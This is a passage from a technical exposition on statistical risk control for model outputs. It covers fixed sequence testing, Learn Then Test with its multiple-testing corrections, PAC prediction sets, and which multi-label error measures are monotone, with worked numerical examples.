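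The scan does not need monotonicity in any of the four senses. It can return a setting whose true risk exceeds α only if it reaches the first such setting on the list and that setting passes its test. Because the list was fixed in advance, this is a single test of one fixed setting, which passes with probability at most δ. If the setting fails, the scan stops without testing any later ones.

This argument does not depend on the order of the risks, the shape of the sets or the dependence between errors. The risks could rise and fall many times along the list. In the example with ten bad settings, the scan returns a bad one only if the first of the ten passes, and the probability of that is 5.8% in all three cases.

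The order must be fixed without using the calibration data. If the developer sorts the ten bad settings by their number of calibration errors and tests the lowest first, the scan starts with a setting that had few errors by chance, and the failure probability is back to 45% when errors are independent.

The scan must also return the last setting that passed, not the one where it stopped. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) is inconsistent about this. Its main text and formula describe returning the first setting that fails, whereas the algorithm in its appendix correctly returns the last one that passes. The difference may be negligible on a very fine grid with a continuous risk, but not on a coarse grid. If a setting with 2% risk comes just before one with 12% risk, and n = 100, the scan will almost always pass the first and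 fail the second, so returning the one that failed would almost always give a setting whose risk is too high.

### Does the rule of Bates and colleagues need monotonicity?

The rule of Bates and colleagues accepts a setting only if that setting and every safer one pass, which is the same as scanning from the safe end and stopping at the first failure. On a finite grid, the argument above therefore applies to this rule whether or not the risk is monotone.

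Yet Bates and colleagues say that their result depends on monotonicity, and that without it they would need "uniform convergence", a bound that holds at all settings simultaneously. Angelopoulos and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the earlier paper, likewise list risk-controlling prediction sets among the methods that require a monotone risk. Einbinder and colleagues, however, use the argument about the first bad setting to prove that the unmodified procedure controls any risk on a grid fixed in advance, and they present this as a new result.

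The same is true for a continuous range of settings. The derivation below changes only one step of the proof by Bates and colleagues, and does not appear in their paper. It keeps their assumptions that the risk is continuous and that the safest setting has zero risk, but drops the assumption that the risk is monotone.

Instead of the boldest acceptable setting, let λ₀ be the point where the risk first goes above α, starting from the safe end:

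λ₀ = inf{λ : R(λ) > α}.

The risk is continuous and starts at zero, so R(λ₀) = α and every setting up to λ₀ has a risk of at most α. Beyond λ₀, the risk can rise and fall without restriction. If the rule picks a setting λ̂ with R(λ̂) > α, then λ̂ must lie beyond λ₀. The rule reaches λ̂ only if the bound is below α at every setting before it, including λ₀. So R̂⁺(λ₀) < α = R(λ₀), which means the bound is wrong at one fixed point. As before, this has probability at most δ.

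When the risk is monotone, λ₀ and λ* are the same point, and this argument is the original proof. That proof uses monotonicity only to ensure that all the bad settings lie beyond λ*. They lie beyond λ₀ by definition, so this argument does not need monotonicity.

The zero-risk setting gives the developer something valid to return if no other setting passes. Without it, they need the option of returning nothing. Continuity rules out the case where the bounds pass right up to a jump in the risk and the formula returns the setting just after the jump. On a grid, returning the last setting that passed avoids this problem.

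The remark on uniform convergence is correct for a rule that can skip over failures. If the developer is free to take any setting whose bound is below α, such as the boldest, they could choose a bad setting whose bound is too low. A bound that holds for all settings at once prevents this, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any setting that passes such a bound is a valid choice. But they also found its practical performance "quite poor", which they expected, since it solves a harder problem than risk control requires. The VC bound in the previous section, which needed far more examples than the binomial rule, is a bound of this kind. The rule that Bates and colleagues use doesn't skip failures, so it doesn't need a uniform bound.

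The selection rule of Park and colleagues depends on ordered errors, so applying it unchanged to sets that are not nested could break the guarantee. Replacing that rule with a scan is enough to restore the guarantee. A developer would not need a new kind of p-value or a stricter level for each test.

*When to Forget* (2026) uses the scan in this way to choose how an AI agent should edit its working context during long tasks. The method tests a fixed list of editing policies, stops at the first failure and returns the last policy that passed, or leaves the context alone if none did. The policies don't have to be nested, and neither of the two risks the method controls has to be monotone.

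This argument applies only to PAC guarantees. Conformal risk control, which limits the average risk over calibration sets, uses monotonicity differently. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) first proves that monotonicity implies stability, then that stability implies risk control.

### What the scan loses without monotonicity

A scan is valid in any fixed order, but it may stop too early. Suppose four settings, from safest to boldest, have true risks of 2%, 12%, 3% and 4%. With 100 calibration examples and the usual limit of five errors, the second setting fails the test more than 98% of the time. The scan then returns the first setting without testing the two boldest, which were fine. With a monotone risk, the scan could not miss good settings this way, because every setting bolder than a bad one would also be bad.

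Errors that are out of order can stop the scan even if every setting is good. A setting with a true risk of 5% passes about 62% of the time. If ten such settings had independent errors, the scan would pass all ten less than 1% of the time, and fewer than two on average. With nested sets and a monotone loss, ten settings with equal risk make the same errors, so they pass or fail together, and the scan passes all ten about 62% of the time. Independent errors stop the scan much less often when the true risks are well below the limit. At a true risk of 2%, the scan would pass all ten about 86% of the time.

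Monotonicity affects how bold a setting a scan can choose, but if the rule is to take the boldest setting that passes, the guarantee depends on monotonicity.

The order of the list therefore matters for a scan, and the obvious order, slowest first, can be misleading. Lee and colleagues define risk as the probability that a slow reference configuration answers correctly and the candidate doesn't. In their measurements, even the most cautious candidates, those with the strictest threshold for accepting tokens, had some risk. They ran slower than the reference but still failed on some prompts that it got right. A scan that starts with the slowest candidates could stop at one of these before it reaches a faster and better one. For this reason, Lee and colleagues use the scan only as a secondary procedure.

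Einbinder and colleagues had to order settings that are not single numbers. In one experiment, a language model reads a film review piece by piece and may stop early if it is confident enough about whether the review is positive. Each point in the text has its own confidence threshold, so a setting is a list of thresholds. The risk is the accuracy lost by stopping early, among reviews where the model has stopped by a given point, and it is not monotone in the thresholds. Following earlier work, they use half of the labelled data to find a promising list of thresholds. They then start from a rule that never stops early and add these thresholds one by one, from the end of the text backwards, so that each version lets the model stop a little earlier. They test each version on the other half of the data. The first half affects only the order and the candidates, so the guarantee from the second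 half still holds, but only half of the labelled examples are left for the tests.

Forcing the loss to be monotone, as Andéol and colleagues do, doesn't help a scan with yes/no errors. The adjusted loss counts an error if the set fails at the current setting or any safer one. If a setting makes at most k errors under the adjusted loss, then it and every safer setting make at most k errors under the original loss, because the adjusted count includes the errors of each. A scan with the original loss therefore gets at least as far. The adjustment is useful for procedures that need a monotone loss, but a developer willing to stop at the first failure doesn't need it.

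None of these proofs relies on ordered size. It only ensures that the last setting to pass has the smallest sets. When size is not ordered, the developer can choose the passing setting with the smallest sets on the calibration data. This is safe here, even though choosing a setting after seeing the data is usually what breaks such guarantees, because with probability at least 1 − δ every setting that the scan passes has acceptable risk.

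## How Learn Then Test certifies settings by multiple hypothesis testing

Learn Then Test generalizes the scan from the safe end, which tests many settings on the same data and still keeps the PAC guarantee. The developer treats each candidate setting as a separate hypothesis, then uses a correction from classical statistics to keep the chance of any mistake across all the tests at or below δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues released the method in 2021, and the *Annals of Applied Statistics* published it in 2025. It is called Learn Then Test because the developer first trains a model and then tests settings of its output rule, without retraining.

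### The procedure

1. List a finite number of candidate settings, λ₁ to λ_N, before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, state the *null hypothesis* H_j: R(λ_j) > α, which is the claim that the setting's risk is too high.
3. Compute a p-value p_j for each null hypothesis from the calibration data.
4. Apply a correction that keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of certifying at least one bad setting, at or below δ. The settings whose null hypotheses it rejects form the certified set Λ̂.
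5. Deploy any setting in Λ̂, or none if Λ̂ is empty.

The procedure treats a setting as bad until the data show otherwise, so a good setting may fail its test if there is too little data.

These steps don't require nested sets, a monotone loss or settings that lie on a single scale. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, apply the same procedure to anything a developer can change after training, such as a language model's sampling temperature, prompt or the numerical precision of its weights.

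For yes/no losses, the p-value is the binomial one. For graded losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues turn the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound into a p-value. They put α in place of the unknown risk R in its two formulas, use the average calibration loss as t, and take the smaller result. A setting with an average loss of α or more always fails. With 100 examples, α = 10% and an average loss of 4%, the p-value is 0.064, compared with 0.49 from the simple Hoeffding inequality. If every loss were 0 or 1, the exact binomial p-value would be 0.024, so the exact version is worth using where it applies. P-values are more convenient here than upper confidence bounds because most corrections compare them with levels stricter than δ, and a developer using bounds would have to recompute each one for each level.

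Some risks concern only part of the data. If a classifier may decline to answer, one natural risk is its error rate on the inputs it does answer, which can rise or fall as it answers more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute the p-value from the answered calibration examples alone. In a test on ImageNet, with 5,000 calibration images and α = 15%, they excluded settings at which the classifier answered fewer than 25. A setting with very few answers cannot be certified even if all of them are right. With α = δ = 10%, the test needs at least 22 answers, so a setting at which the classifier answers only 15 of 100 calibration inputs fails.

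### Why any certified setting will do

The main theorem is that any correction with a family-wise error rate of at most δ gives

P(R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in Λ̂) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof is short. The statement inside the brackets is false only if Λ̂ contains a setting whose risk exceeds α. The null hypothesis for that setting is true, so the correction has rejected it wrongly. The probability of at least one such rejection is the family-wise error rate, which is at most δ. If Λ̂ is empty, the statement holds automatically.

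The theorem guarantees that, with high probability over the draw of the calibration set, all the certified settings have risk at most α at once. The developer can therefore choose any of them, such as the one with the smallest prediction sets or the fastest responses, and can use the same calibration data to make the choice.

The guarantee does not cover the measurement the developer uses to choose among the certified settings. If they pick the setting with the smallest average set size on the calibration data, that average is probably somewhat too low, because they selected the setting for its low average. A fresh sample would give a less biased estimate.

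The freedom to choose any certified setting depends on controlling the family-wise error rate. Farzaneh and Simeone also describe corrections for the *false discovery rate*, which here means the expected share of certified settings that are bad. In multi-label problems, the same term refers to wrong labels in a prediction set. These corrections certify more settings, but if one of 20 certified settings is bad, the share is only 5%, and a developer who always picks the boldest setting will still deploy the bad one if it is the boldest.

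### Three corrections on one example

Suppose n = 100, α = δ = 10%, the loss is yes/no, and the developer has listed seven settings from safest to riskiest. On the calibration data, the settings produce 1, 3, 2, 5, 8, 4 and 5 errors, in that order.

| Setting | Errors | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence | Holm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | certified | certified | certified |
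| 2 | 3 | 0.0078 | certified | certified | certified |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0019 | certified | certified | certified |
| 4 | 5 | 0.058 | – | certified | – |
| 5 | 8 | 0.32 | – | – | – |
| 6 | 4 | 0.024 | – | – | certified |
| 7 | 5 | 0.058 | – | – | – |

The error count falls from 8 to 4 between settings 5 and 6, which could not happen with nested sets and a monotone loss. Choosing the least conservative setting that passes is guaranteed to work only under those conditions, so the rule has no guarantee here. It would choose setting 7, whose p-value is below 0.1.

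The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of settings, N, and certifies those with p-values of at most δ/N. Here that threshold is 0.0143, and only settings 1 to 3 meet it. Each bad setting passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N bad settings, so adding their probabilities shows that the probability of any of them passing is at most δ. This bound holds however the p-values depend on each other.

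The Bonferroni correction becomes stricter as more settings are tested. With 100 calibration examples, a setting can make at most five errors and pass if it is the only one tested, three if there are seven settings, two if there are 50, and none if there are 1,000. With 3,765 or more settings, even one with no errors fails. The effect is much smaller in large samples. With 5,000 examples, going from one setting to 1,000 lowers the permitted error rate from about 9.4% to about 8.4%.

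Fixed sequence testing is the scan from the last section. Settings 1 to 4 pass at the full level of 0.1 and setting 5 fails, so the procedure never tests settings 6 and 7.

The rule of Bates and colleagues for risk-controlling prediction sets would also choose setting 4 here. The *Risk Control* documentation for MAPIE, a Python library, lists their method for monotone risks and Learn Then Test for a wider range of risks, including non-monotone ones. But on a fixed grid, with matching p-values and confidence bounds, the two methods can perform the same scan, as they do here.

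*Holm's procedure* improves on Bonferroni by raising the level after each success. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with δ/7, the next with δ/6, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here it certifies settings 1, 3 and 2, in that order. Setting 6 has the next smallest p-value, 0.024, and passes because the level is now δ/4 = 0.025. Setting 4 fails because its p-value, 0.058, is above δ/3.

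Holm's procedure sorts the settings using the calibration data, which would invalidate a fixed sequence test, but it remains valid because it tests at stricter levels. Suppose m of the settings are bad. Until the procedure certifies one of them, all m remain uncertified, so the level is at most δ/m. Certifying a bad setting therefore requires at least one of the m to have a p-value of at most δ/m, which happens with probability at most δ.

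Holm's procedure never certifies fewer settings than Bonferroni, and in this example it certifies a setting after setting 5 that looks good. Fixed sequence testing cannot certify that setting in the listed order, but it does certify setting 4, which Holm's procedure does not. Neither Holm's procedure nor fixed sequence testing is better in general.

Running both procedures and keeping every setting that either certifies could double the failure probability to 20%, because each has its own chance of a mistake. If the developer instead runs each at level δ/2, both certify only settings 1 to 3. The developer has to choose the correction and the list before looking at the results.

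Settings 4 and 7 made the same number of errors and so have the same p-value, but fixed sequence testing certifies only setting 4. The developer could test setting 4 at the full level because they had committed to testing it before setting 5 and to stopping at the first failure.

### Several starts and graphs

Angelopoulos and colleagues also run fixed sequence testing from several starting points. With s starts, each sequence uses level δ/s and stops at the first setting it fails to certify. The probability that any sequence wrongly certifies a setting is at most the sum of the s individual error probabilities, which is at most δ.

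In the example, starting at settings 1 and 6 would certify settings 1 to 3 and 6. Setting 4 now fails because the level is only 0.05. Starting at settings 1 and 5 would certify only settings 1 to 3, because the second sequence fails immediately. Extra starts help when one of them falls in a good region, and a developer who doesn't know where those regions are can spread the starts evenly along the list.

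*Sequential graphical testing* is more flexible. The developer gives each setting a share of δ and draws weighted arrows between settings. When a setting's p-value is at or below its share, the procedure certifies the setting and passes its share along its arrows according to their weights. Arrows that led to the certified setting now lead to the settings its own arrows pointed to. The procedure stops when no remaining setting has a p-value at or below its share.

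Fixed sequence testing is the graph in which the first setting starts with all of δ and each certified setting passes its share to the next. Holm's procedure is the graph in which all settings start with equal shares of δ and each certified setting divides its share equally among all the others.

The *fallback procedure* is between these two. It starts with a share for each setting, and each certified setting passes its accumulated share to the next. In the example, the shares start at 0.0143 each, so setting 2 has 0.0286, setting 3 has 0.0429 and setting 4 has 0.0571. Setting 4 has a p-value of 0.0576 and fails by 0.0005. Its accumulated share is not passed on, and setting 6 has only its original 0.0143, which is too little. If the developer had given 0.06 to setting 1 and 0.04 to setting 6, the same chain would have certified settings 1 to 4 and 6. It is easy to design this graph after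 seeing the results, but the method does not allow that.

The proof resembles the one for Holm's procedure. Before the first mistake, the procedure has taken shares only from good settings. Even if it had taken the shares of all good settings, the shares of the bad settings would add up to at most δ. The probability that any bad setting has a p-value at or below its share is therefore at most δ.

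### Several risks at once

A developer may need to control more than one risk. Suppose a code-generation tool returns a set of programs for each request, and the set can lack a correct program on at most 10% of requests and be too long to read on at most 25%. A setting is then bad if either risk exceeds its limit.

To control two risks, Learn Then Test computes a p-value for each and uses the larger one. If the p-values are 0.03 and 0.08, the setting's p-value is 0.08. This is valid without correcting for the number of risks. If a setting is bad, at least one of its risks exceeds its limit. For any threshold u, the larger p-value is at most u only if the p-value for that risk is also at most u, which happens with probability at most u. When a setting passes, the guarantee applies to both limits together.

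Requiring a setting to pass both tests makes good settings harder to certify. If a setting would pass each test 80% of the time, it would pass both between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on how the errors are related.

Controlling two risks can also leave the developer with no safe end of the threshold range to start from. A low threshold gives long sets, while a high one often misses the correct program, so acceptable settings, if there are any, are in the middle. A scan that starts at either end fails on its first test, even though each risk is monotone by itself. Holm's procedure or a sequence with several starts can still find acceptable settings in the middle.

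### Several parameters

With two or more parameters, the settings form a grid, and their number grows quickly. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate an image classifier with two thresholds. One determines when the classifier rejects an image as unlike its training data, and the other which labels go into the prediction set. They allow the classifier to reject at most 5% of normal images and to miss the true label on at most 1% of those it accepts. With 1,001 values for each threshold, there are just over a million settings, and Bonferroni would test each at a level of about 0.0000001.

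They compare several ways of spending δ more efficiently:

- A fallback graph divides δ equally among the values of the first threshold, starting at the safe end of the second, and passes the shares towards bolder settings.
- A "Hamming" graph puts all of δ on one corner of the grid and spreads it outwards, so that settings the same number of steps away can receive equal shares.
- A two-stage scan uses δ/2 to choose the first threshold and then scans along the second.

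Learn Then Test calibrated a classifier with 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. Graphical testing exceeded the risk limits in 10% of the splits, exactly the chosen δ, so the correction used nearly all of the permitted failure probability. The calibrated classifier also rejected more than 99% of the ImageNet pictures used as unfamiliar inputs. The Hamming graph was less powerful than the alternatives here, although it was expected to do well when many settings near the starting corner pass.

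A graph is harder to design by hand when every parameter affects every risk. The same paper calibrates an object detector with three thresholds, which mainly affect how many objects it reports, how large their outlines are and how many class labels each one gets. Changing any threshold can change all three risks, and the settings have no obvious order from safe to risky.

### Learning the order from separate data

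The developer can use part of the data to find a good order and the rest to test it. For the object detector, Angelopoulos and colleagues use *split fixed sequence testing*. They compute a p-value for each of the three risks at every setting on the first part of the data. They then build a path by choosing the setting whose three p-values are all closest to 0, then the one whose p-values are closest to a slightly higher value, and so on up to 1. The path runs from settings that look safe on every risk to settings that look about equally doubtful on every risk. They test along it on the second part of the data, at full level δ, until the first failure.

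As in the film-review experiment of Einbinder and colleagues, the guarantee holds because the second part of the data was not used to choose the path.

A good testing order can certify more settings. In the seven-setting example, suppose separate data had shown that setting 5 was weak, and the developer had moved it to the end of the list before calibration. With the same error counts, fixed sequence testing would then certify settings 1 to 4, 6 and 7. The developer could deploy setting 7 with a guarantee, which the uncorrected rule did not provide when it chose the same setting.

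*Pareto testing*, a method by Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues that Farzaneh and Simeone describe, also excludes some settings from testing. It is for developers who have one or more risks to control and other goals, such as speed. A setting is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other setting is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If setting A has a 4% error rate and takes ten seconds, and setting B has a 6% error rate and takes twelve, there is no reason to deploy B, so there is no reason to test it. Pareto testing estimates the frontier from data, orders the settings on it and applies fixed sequence testing to them. As with any learned order, the data used to find the frontier must be separate from the data used for the tests.

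Splitting the labelled data makes good settings harder to certify, especially when examples are scarce. If a developer with 100 examples uses half to choose the order, the remaining 50 permit only one error (2%), whereas the full sample would permit five (5%). A setting with a true risk of 5% would then pass its test about 28% of the time, compared with 62% on the full sample. For a developer with 10,000 examples, giving up half lowers the permitted error rate only from 9.6% to about 9.4%. A developer with few examples is probably better off basing the order on prior knowledge or on validation data left over from training the model.

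### What the corrections cost in practice

Angelopoulos and colleagues compare corrections in a simulation with a V-shaped risk, which is too high at both ends of the range and acceptable only in the middle. They use 5,000 calibration examples, 1,000 settings from 0.001 to 1 and δ = 10%, and losses at neighbouring settings are correlated. With α = 20%, the highest setting certified is 0.56 for both Bonferroni and fixed sequence testing, while a uniform bound certifies none. Taking the highest setting whose average calibration loss is below α gives 0.73, but without a guarantee.

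These figures are hard to reconcile with a sample of 5,000. The uncorrected rule reaches 0.61 at α = 10%, so the average loss at that setting must be about 10%. When α is 20%, a 10% loss on 5,000 examples gives a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁰, and Bonferroni for 1,000 settings only requires a p-value of at most 0.0001. Bonferroni should therefore have certified at least 0.61 at α = 20%, unless the risk curve was different for each α. The results look more like those from about 100 examples, so they probably exaggerate how conservative a correction is at the stated sample size.

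An experiment with real data gives a more modest estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues predict the medical spending of American households, and can decline to predict when the error is likely to be large. They calibrate on 3,946 households. Fixed sequence testing lowers the refusal rate by a little over five percentage points compared with the more conservative methods.

Part of the loss comes from ignoring the dependence between tests at neighbouring settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried to account for this dependence by estimating the correlations from the calibration data with a bootstrap, which simulates how far the average losses could vary together by chance. The method is valid only in the limit of large samples. It made mistakes too often in their experiments, and they advise against using it.

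The finite list of settings can also be too coarse. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the score for unfamiliar images always fell between 0.890 and 0.899. Of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, only about nine are in that interval, and the rest accept every image or reject every image. Angelopoulos and colleagues rescaled the score by hand, and suggest that a developer could use the training data to rescale it. A finer grid would also work, but with Bonferroni every extra setting makes the test stricter for all the others. Under fixed sequence testing the level stays the same, though each extra setting is another place where the scan might stop.

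The developer also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose a setting makes six errors in 100 and narrowly fails, and the developer then labels 50 more examples and tests it again. A bad setting now has two chances to pass, but the ordinary p-value accounts for only one. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an adaptive version of Learn Then Test whose guarantee holds no matter when the developer stops. It keeps a running score for each setting, much like the gambler's money in the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound. The developer can also use the results so far to choose which setting to evaluate next, which can greatly reduce the number of evaluations.

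The certified set may be empty. This is the right result if every setting on the list is bad, and in that case it occurs with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is also empty when good settings exist but the sample is too small to certify any of them. PAC prediction sets can fall back on returning every possible answer, and this fallback also works here if the developer has a setting known to have zero risk.

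### Sequential testing in PAC prediction sets

*Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) applies sequential testing to PAC prediction sets. Its goal is to make large prediction sets easier to read. For example, a classifier can return the category "gymnastic apparatus" instead of listing many types of gymnastics equipment. For a question whose answer is a year, the model can return a few intervals.

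The method looks for the smallest structured set whose labels have a total score of at least τ, a minimum that Zhang and colleagues set. Higher values of τ are safer. In the notation used so far, λ = 1 − τ, so the total must be at least 1 − λ.

These sets are not always nested. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.45 to 1912, 0.30 to 1945 and 0.25 to 1946, and the answer has to be a single interval. At λ = 0.6, the set needs a total score of at least 0.4, and the smallest interval that qualifies is 1912 alone. At the safer setting λ = 0.5, it needs at least 0.5, and the smallest interval is 1945–1946. If the correct answer is 1912, the safer set excludes it even though the set at λ = 0.6 includes it. The sizes are still ordered, because raising the required score can never make the smallest qualifying set smaller.

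Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the binomial error budget of Park and colleagues but replace the original threshold rule with a scan from the safe end. For label hierarchies, they find the smallest set by integer programming. The guarantee doesn't depend on finding the true minimum, so a developer can use a faster approximate method, as long as they use the same one in calibration and deployment.

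This PAC prediction set algorithm is already an instance of Learn Then Test. A threshold stays within the budget exactly when its binomial p-value is below δ, and the scan is fixed sequence testing. The paper nevertheless presents the PAC guarantee as an extension of Learn Then Test, which it cites as the basis for an average guarantee. The procedure requires neither nested sets nor a monotone risk.

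The same paper's guarantee on average risk is less secure, because Learn Then Test limits the probability that the chosen setting is bad, which does not imply an average risk of at most α. Zhang and colleagues' test for this guarantee also allows one error too many. With n = 100 and α = 10%, it accepts up to ten misses. Even for ordinary nested sets with a fine grid and continuous scores, the average miss rate would be 11/101, or about 10.9%.

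## Which error measures are monotone in multi-label problems

Thresholding a score always produces nested sets, unlike the intervals of Zhang and colleagues, which are not always nested, so only the loss can break monotonicity. When an input can have more than one correct label, there are several losses to choose from, and not all of them are monotone.

### Two kinds of multi-label problem

"Multi-label" can describe problems where several labels are true at once and the user wants them all, or problems where several outputs are acceptable and the user needs only one. In the first kind, a photograph may show a person, a dog and a bicycle, and a tagging tool that returns only "dog" misses two labels. In the second kind, a user may ask for a sorting function, and a second working program adds little once the set contains one.

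The two problems differ in what the user needs, so the same data can lead to either one. For example, when several drugs may treat an infection, a pharmacist checking stock wants the full list, while a doctor writing a prescription needs one drug that works.

Let Y be the correct labels for an input and S the prediction set. The table shows how six error measures change as S grows.

| Error measure | Definition | As the set grows |
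| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing every correct output | 1 if S contains nothing from Y, otherwise 0 | falls or stays the same |
| Missing any true label | 1 if S lacks at least one label in Y, otherwise 0 | falls or stays the same |
| Missed share | share of Y that is not in S | falls or stays the same |
| Any false item | 1 if S contains at least one label outside Y, otherwise 0 | rises or stays the same |
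| False share | share of S that is not in Y | may rise or fall |
| Error among answered questions | share of wrong answers among the questions a tool chooses to answer | may rise or fall as the tool answers more |

The false share is the false discovery proportion from the earlier table of counterexamples, and its population average is the *false discovery rate*. The average missed share is often called the false negative rate.

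When a set gains a label, a loss that depends only on which true labels are missing cannot rise, and a loss that depends only on whether the set contains a false label cannot fall. The share of labels in the set that are false can rise or fall, because its denominator is the size of the set. If f of the m labels are false, adding another false label changes the share from f/m to (f + 1)/(m + 1), which is no lower, while adding a true label changes it to f/(m + 1), which is no higher.

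Suppose the true labels are a, b and c, and lowering the threshold adds labels in the order a, x, b, y, c.

| Set | Missing every correct output | Missing any true label | Missed share | Any false item | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| a, x | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a, x, b | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| a, x, b, y | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a, x, b, y, c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/5 |

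With a limit of 40% on the share of false labels, the sets of one, three and five labels would be acceptable, but those of two and four would not.

Measures that combine missed and false items can also rise or fall as S grows. In this example, one minus the overlap (the number of labels in both S and Y, divided by the number in either) goes from 2/3 to 3/4, 1/2, 3/5 and 2/5 as labels are added to S. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives object detection as a typical case, because its losses must balance false detections against true ones.

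For any set, the loss for missing at least one true label is at least as high as the share of true labels missed, which is at least as high as the loss for missing all of them. Likewise, the loss for including any false item is at least as high as the share of false items in the set. A developer who keeps the stricter risk below α therefore keeps the milder one below α too, though usually with a more cautious threshold than necessary.

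### When small sets are the safe ones

The any-false-item loss runs in the opposite direction to a monotone loss as defined earlier, because high thresholds, which give small sets, are now safer than low ones. The algorithm of Park and colleagues still works in reverse. For each calibration input, the developer records the highest score of any false label, sorts these scores from highest to lowest, and keeps only labels that score above the (k+1)-th. With 100 examples and α = δ = 10%, the budget k is 5, so if the six highest scores are 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, the tool returns only labels that score above 0.85. If no threshold qualifies, the tool can return the empty set, which contains no false labels.

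High thresholds are again the natural place to start for the false share, but they are not guaranteed to be safe. The false share of an empty set is 0/0, so its value must be set by convention. If it counts as zero, returning nothing always satisfies the limit.

A developer can change the weights in a loss for missed labels without losing monotonicity. Bates and colleagues do this for images of polyps, growths that doctors look for during a colonoscopy. Each pixel is a possible label, and the prediction set is the region that may contain a polyp. If an image shows one polyp of 900 pixels and another of 100, a set that covers only the large one misses a whole polyp but only 10% of the polyp pixels. They therefore compute the missed share for each polyp and average the results, which gives a loss of 50% here. Adding pixels to the set still cannot raise the loss. With 1,000 calibration images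 and α = δ = 10%, their method controlled this risk, and the average set was about as large as the average polyp.

### Averaging the false share over many inputs

The false share of a single photograph can jump up and down, but the average over many photographs is often much smoother because different photographs gain true and false labels at different thresholds, so many of the jumps cancel out. If lower-scoring labels are more likely to be false, the average tends to rise as the threshold falls.

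If a model's probabilities are exactly right and labels are added from most to least probable, the expected share of false labels in a set cannot fall as the set grows. Suppose the model correctly gives three labels for a photograph probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The expected false share is 10% for the top label alone, 25% for the top two and 40% for all three. In general, it is one minus the average probability of the labels in the set, and each new label has a probability no higher than those already there. The average over photographs cannot fall either, if empty sets are counted as zero.

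Real models make systematic mistakes, which averaging does not remove. Suppose every photograph gets one label with a score near 0.9 that is right only 70% of the time, and two labels with scores near 0.8 that are each right 95% of the time. At a threshold of 0.85, an average of 30% of the returned labels are false. At 0.75 the average falls to about 13%, because the two added labels are more reliable. If α is 20%, a scan that starts at high thresholds and stops at the first failure accepts only the settings that return nothing, because it fails at 0.85 and never reaches 0.75.

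Angelopoulos and colleagues say the false discovery rate "may be nearly monotone" and use this to choose the order of their tests. This is safe because fixed sequence testing is valid for any order chosen in advance. Near monotonicity would not justify taking the least conservative threshold that passes, which requires the loss on each example to be monotone in the threshold.

How close a risk comes to being monotone depends on the task. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, an experiment on polyp images controls the share of marked pixels that are not part of a polyp. With 500 calibration images, ignoring non-monotonicity let the average risk exceed its limit by an estimated 0.007 percentage points. Polyp images are a favourable case because adding one pixel hardly changes the false share of a region with thousands of pixels, whereas adding one label to a photograph can change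 the false share of its labels from 0 to 1/2.

### Two experiments on the same photographs

Microsoft Common Objects in Context (MS COCO) is a collection of everyday photographs labeled with 80 object categories. Bates and colleagues used it to control the missed share, and Angelopoulos and colleagues the false share. Both used the TResNet classifier, with 4,000 photographs for calibration and 1,000 for testing.

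Bates and colleagues set α and δ to 10% and chose the threshold with the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method controlled the risk and gave sets of reasonable size. A conformal method that counts a photograph as an error if the set lacks any of its true labels returned larger sets. If 100 photographs show five objects each, and the sets omit one object from each of 30 photographs, the average missed share is 6%, but 30% of the photographs count as errors under this stricter loss. The conformal method had only an average guarantee, which is usually easier to meet than a PAC guarantee, so its larger sets must come from the stricter loss.

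Angelopoulos and colleagues first limited the false discovery rate to 20%, again with δ at 10%, and compared several ways of choosing the threshold across 100 random splits. All the methods with a finite-sample guarantee controlled the risk. Fixed sequence testing came closest to the limit, while the uniform bound was far below it.

They then repeated the experiment with a limit of 50%. The table gives the number of labels per photograph at several percentiles.

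| Method | 50% (median) | 75% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform bound | 5 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 9 | 13 | 21 | 24 |
| Fixed sequence, several starts | 6 | 9 | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| Fixed sequence | 6 | 9 | 13 | 21 | 26 |

Larger sets are better here, because the aim is to return as many labels as the limit on false ones allows. Fixed sequence testing returns the largest sets, but only by a label or two, because correcting for many tests makes little difference with 4,000 examples. A limit of 50% is also very loose, since half of the labels the user sees may be wrong.

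Controlling one of these risks guarantees almost nothing about the other, so a developer who cares about both has to test both. If a photograph shows three objects, returning all 80 categories gives a missed share of zero but a false share of 96%. Returning only one correct label reduces the false share to zero but raises the missed share to 67%.

### Are PAC prediction sets limited to a single label?

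Xu and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for replacing PAC prediction sets with Learn Then Test. They write in the abstract that the single-label framework "cannot accommodate the multiple valid outputs" of code generation, but in the introduction they say only that PAC prediction sets do "not easily accommodate" them.

The criticism is fair when applied to the original yes/no formulation. Khakhar and colleagues require a set that contains "the true program", a single reference answer for each request. The algorithm of Park and colleagues likewise records the score of the true label, which assumes there is only one.

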